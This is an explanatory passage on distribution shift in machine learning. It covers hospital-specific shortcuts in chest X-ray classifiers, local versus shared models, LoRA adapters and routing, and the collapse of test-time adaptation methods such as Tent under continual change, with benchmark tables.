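A network can easily learn to tell which hospital a real film came from. The one Zech and colleagues trained made almost no mistakes on films from NIH and Mount Sinai, and it recognised 95.6% of those from Indiana. Cropping out the marker would not have hidden where a film came from, because on an average NIH film, about 36 of the 49 regions the researchers examined were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

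But knowing the domain removes the conflict only between domains for which there is data. That network had trained on films from all three hospitals. It would have had no films from a fourth hospital, and the system would also need some way to learn what the marker means there.

### The case for local models

A hospital that will use a model only on its own patients may not care how it performs elsewhere. On this view, developers should ask whether a model works where doctors will use it, rather than aim for performance at every hospital.

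The X-ray study offers some support. Zech and colleagues trained networks on each hospital's films separately and on both sets together, and measured the AUC of each:

| Training films | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both, pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Adding the other hospital's films made little difference at either hospital. The score of 0.931 on the pooled films came largely from telling the hospitals apart, since a rule that ignored the images and ranked films by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. In the last column, the joint network did best at Indiana, although there were so few cases there that the difference could be chance. Pooled data may be most useful to a hospital that has no data of its own.

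Probabilities transferred worse than rankings. When a network's predicted probability of pneumonia rises by one point, the actual rate should also rise by one point. It rose by about 0.05 points when the Mount Sinai network was used at NIH, and by about 10 points when the NIH network was used at Mount Sinai. A correction tuned at one site can also fail at another. For example, the cut-offs that Chapagai and colleagues tuned at NIH failed at Stanford.

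Evidence from intensive care also supports this. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* reports that simpler models trained only on local data often outperform complex models trained elsewhere. The anchor regression study also found that a small amount of local data was very valuable at a Chinese children's hospital.

### What local models leave unsolved

A model trained at one hospital can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's scanners stored images with inverted colours and added distinctive text, and pneumonia was less common in that department than on the wards. Zech and colleagues noticed these differences between the images only when they looked through them by hand. A local model could use them to predict the diagnosis, and would score well on local test films until the hospital replaced its scanners.

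A model can learn a shortcut that works at every hospital but is useless for diagnosing untreated patients. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. Zech and colleagues point out that such a network might miss the condition in an emergency department, where patients have not yet received a tube. Testing might not expose the problem, either locally or at other hospitals.

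Small hospitals may not have enough cases to train and test their own models. Indiana's 3,807 films included 39 with pneumonia. Even with all 39 used for testing, the 95% confidence interval for the Mount Sinai network's AUC at Indiana ran from 0.674 to 0.838, wide enough to include both poor and fairly good performance. If Indiana had trained its own network and kept a fifth of its films for testing, it would have had about eight pneumonia cases to test on.

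A hospital's own patients and practices also change. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays that scored an AUC of 0.76 on a set of patients from February 2020 to February 2021, and 0.67 on another set from the same institution from March 2020 to January 2022. The periods overlap, so time may not fully explain the difference, but the result shows that a single hospital can be too broad to treat as one domain.

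Each local model needs its own validation, repeated after every update. If 100 hospitals each update their model once a year, they need 100 validations a year, and many hospitals lack the staff to do them. A shared model reduces this work only partly, because good results at one hospital do not guarantee good results at another.

### Adapters and routing

Between one shared model and many separate ones lies a compromise, in which every domain uses the same large network plus a small set of weights of its own, called an *adapter*. With LoRA, the low-rank method described earlier, a layer's weights at hospital k are

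W_k = W₀ + A_k B_k,

where W₀ is frozen and shared, and A_k and B_k belong to that hospital. The system switches in the right adapter for each film. Training NIH's adapter cannot harm Indiana, because the system never uses it on Indiana's films. With a network and adapters of the size in the earlier LoRA comparison, ten hospitals would need about 173 million numbers, compared with 855 million for ten full copies.

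When the domain is not recorded, a *router* estimates it from the input. The system can use the most likely adapter or combine them all:

f(x) = Σ q_k(x) f_k(x),

where f_k is the network with adapter k, and q_k(x) is the estimated probability that input x comes from domain k.

These probabilities add up to 1, so the router assigns every input to the known domains, even an input that comes from none of them. Suppose a new hospital has the same scanners as NIH but uses the marker as Indiana does. The router would choose NIH's adapter, which relies on the marker and would be right 30% of the time, while a model that used only the shadow would be right 80% of the time.

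Giving the router a "none of these" option lets it send unfamiliar films to a radiologist or to a fallback model that uses only the shadow. This precaution would not help here, because the films look familiar and only the marker's meaning has changed. Detecting that change requires labels or a reliable second feature, like the one used to relearn the marker without labels. Resemblance to known domains was also a weak guide in the experiments by Chattopadhyay and colleagues.

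### Adapting without labels at test time

Instead of choosing among models prepared in advance, a system can keep training on the inputs it receives. *Test-time adaptation* does this with unlabelled inputs and without the source data. An influential method comes from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, and uses the model's own confidence as the training signal. It measures confidence by entropy,

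H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. A prediction of 90% for one class and 10% for another has an entropy of 0.33, and an even split has 0.69. Tent works on one batch of images at a time:

1. In each normalization layer, the model subtracts the batch's average from every channel of features and divides by the batch's standard deviation. It discards the averages and deviations stored during training.
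2. The layer multiplies each channel by a scale γ and adds a shift β, and the network goes on to predict labels for the batch.
3. The method calculates the average entropy of the predictions and changes γ and β slightly to lower it. The other weights, more than 99% of the total, stay fixed.
4. The next batch uses the new γ and β.

Tent relies on two patterns its inventors observed in predictions on corrupted photographs. Confident predictions were more often right, and heavier corruption made predictions less confident.

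On CIFAR-100-C, a set of small photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, the error rate was 67.2% without adaptation. Step 1 alone cut it to 42.6% and Tent to 37.3%, so most of the gain came from recalculating averages, which requires no training. On ImageNet-C, the corresponding set of larger photographs, the error rate was 49.9% with step 1 alone and 44.0% with Tent.

The method failed when a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, raising the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. DANN had failed on the same pair. Lowering the entropy makes the most likely label even more likely, whether or not it is right, and in this case most of the labels were wrong to begin with. A useless network can also minimize the objective, because giving every image the same label with complete certainty produces an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value.

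For the same reason, Tent could not repair a reversed feature. A classifier that confidently follows the marker at Indiana would only become more confident in it. Most tests do not cover such cases. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) points out that research on test-time adaptation relies mainly on covariate shift from image corruptions, where the correct label stays the same.

### Collapse under continual change

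In early tests, researchers adapted the model to one kind of corruption, then restored its original weights before the next. In real use, conditions keep changing and the weights are not restored, so adapting to current images can make the model worse on later ones.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for this in *RDumb*, with runs of 7.5 million images. Each image has two corruptions, and within each run one slowly fades as the other grows, for example from fog to blur. They kept the difficulty roughly constant, so a fall in accuracy reflects damage to the model. They call a model *collapsed* if it does worse than the original, unadapted model.

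The table gives accuracy for ResNet-50 at three levels of difficulty.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recalculated averages only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA: resets a few weights at every step | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA: filters images | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA: filters images and penalises change | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
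| RDumb: filters images and resets periodically | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent collapsed at every level, although it does better than step 1 alone in short runs. One remedy is to filter the images used for adaptation. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports that adapting on images with high entropy can hurt performance, so ETA and EATA ignore predictions whose entropy is above a threshold. With 1,000 classes, the threshold is about 2.8 and the maximum entropy is 6.9. Both methods also skip images whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones. Filtering alone was not enough, since ETA still collapsed on the two harder levels.

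EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights. The penalty prevented collapse with ResNet-50 but not with a vision transformer, which scored 38.5% at the medium level with EATA and 42.0% without adaptation.

RDumb is a deliberately crude method that runs ETA and restores all the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. It matched or beat the more complex methods on every benchmark in the study, and it raised the vision transformer's accuracy to 50.2%. This seems to work because ETA adapts quickly and deteriorates slowly. In separate tests, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 steps, so a reset causes only a short period of poorer predictions. Resetting at any interval from 500 to 2,000 steps gave nearly the same result.

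### Do periodic resets still hold up?

Newer methods outperform periodic resets on this benchmark, though only slightly at the easier levels. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset a model only when its predictions in a batch are more concentrated on a few classes than in the recent past. They restore the layers nearest the output first, because errors from wrong labels tend to start there, and restore more layers when the predictions are more concentrated.

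They added both kinds of reset to ROID, a 2024 method that continually mixes the original weights back into the adapted ones:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with periodic full resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with adaptive partial resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

Resetting on a fixed schedule did worse when the corruptions changed at irregular intervals. In one such run at the hard level, periodic resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while adaptive resets raised it to 21.6%. Still, periodic resets, an old baseline, remain competitive with some recent work. Added to ETA, they averaged 32.9% over the three levels, compared with 30.7% for ReservoirTTA, a 2025 method.

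Another common safeguard gives the model a *teacher*, a second copy that supplies the labels for training. The teacher's weights are usually a slow-moving average of the adapting model, the *student*:

teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) shows that this only delays collapse. With the usual β of 0.999, the original weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher has absorbed the student's errors, and the student trains on them as labels.

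They compared this with a teacher that never changes. Four methods ended at least a point below the unadapted model in 21 of 40 long tests with changing teachers, and in three with fixed ones. With fixed teachers, the share of images that the original model classified correctly but the adapted model got wrong also stopped growing, which suggests less forgetting.

A fixed teacher also limits how much the model can learn. On ImageNet-C repeated 20 times, a fixed teacher cut CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. After 100 repetitions, however, CoTTA with a slow-moving teacher had much lower accuracy than CoTTA with a fixed one. The best choice therefore depends on how long the model will run, which a developer may not know.

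In the same study, RDumb had the highest average accuracy over five long benchmarks (53.3%) when images arrived in batches of 64. With batches of 10, its accuracy fell to 46.2%, below the 48.8% of the best method with a fixed teacher.

### Costs that accuracy does not show

Adaptation takes time, but in most comparisons of methods, no images are missed while the model adapts. Sreeram and colleagues tested nine methods under time limits, in 240 combinations of limit and image corruption. The method that was most often the best without a limit was not the best in 211 of them. If images arrive at a fixed rate and adaptation doubles the processing time, the system may miss half of them, and it would have to be twice as accurate on the rest to get as many right as a system that doesn't adapt.

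Vision-language models such as CLIP have gained little from recent methods for adapting them during use. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 such methods under equal conditions. On ten specialised datasets, a small CLIP model averaged 55.8% without adaptation and 57.8% with TPT, an early method that adjusts the text prompt for each image separately. None of the later single-image methods had a higher average than TPT. Methods that learn from a stream of images did somewhat better, averaging up to 59.4%.

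The adapted models were also overconfident. TPT raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 5.7 to 11.3 points, and the most accurate method raised it to 32.2. Models adapted to single images became slightly worse at recognising when an object belonged to none of the available classes. If a system uses confidence to decide when to call a radiologist, adaptation could therefore make it less safe even as its accuracy improves.

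### Self-distillation and unseen domains

Tent learns from predictions that contain no more information than the model already had. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving 4D Perception via Self-Distillation*, instead train a student network to match the output of a teacher that receives more input. Their method, SelfEvo, improves models that reconstruct the three-dimensional scene and camera positions from video. The teacher receives a set of frames, and the student receives a random subset of them. More frames usually allow a better reconstruction, so the teacher's output can be worth copying even though the two networks start out identical. The training uses no labels and takes place on a collection of videos before the model goes back into use.

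The main experiment trained a model called VGGT on videos from computer games. The study measured all three quantities that adaptation can affect. The table shows the average relative error in estimated depth, where lower is better.

| Role | Videos | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Game scenes (OmniGeo) | 0.346 | 0.278 |
| Earlier benchmark | Sintel | 0.300 | 0.283 |
| Earlier benchmark | Bonn | 0.055 | 0.046 |
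| Earlier benchmark | KITTI | 0.074 | 0.047 |
| Unseen | Robot arms (DROID) | 0.306 | 0.268 |
| Unseen | First-person video (HOI4D) | 0.044 | 0.030 |

All the errors fell, so adapting to the games did not cause forgetting or reduce robustness on these tests. Like the pathology networks, VGGT improved more broadly after training without task labels. A plausible reason is that the geometry relating a scene to its images is the same in a game and in a kitchen, so the domains do not conflict.

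Ordinary fine-tuning on the game videos' labels was less consistent. It raised the error on Bonn from 0.055 to 0.081 but lowered it on DROID. How it compared with SelfEvo on DROID depends on how the researchers aligned the predicted depths with the true ones. With one alignment, fine-tuning had an error of 0.281 and SelfEvo 0.285. With the other, fine-tuning had 0.264 and SelfEvo 0.243. The paper also reports 0.268 for SelfEvo under the first alignment, so it is unclear which method did better there.

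SelfEvo worked better with a moving teacher than with a fixed one, the opposite of what Sójka and colleagues found for long streams. On the game scenes, a fixed teacher left the error at 0.357, slightly higher than before training. The extra frames may explain the difference, because they keep the teacher more accurate than the student as both improve. The length of training may matter too, since Huang and colleagues saw no significant decline in their runs but warn that longer training without labels could still end in collapse. The method also needs a moving camera, because extra frames from a static one add little.
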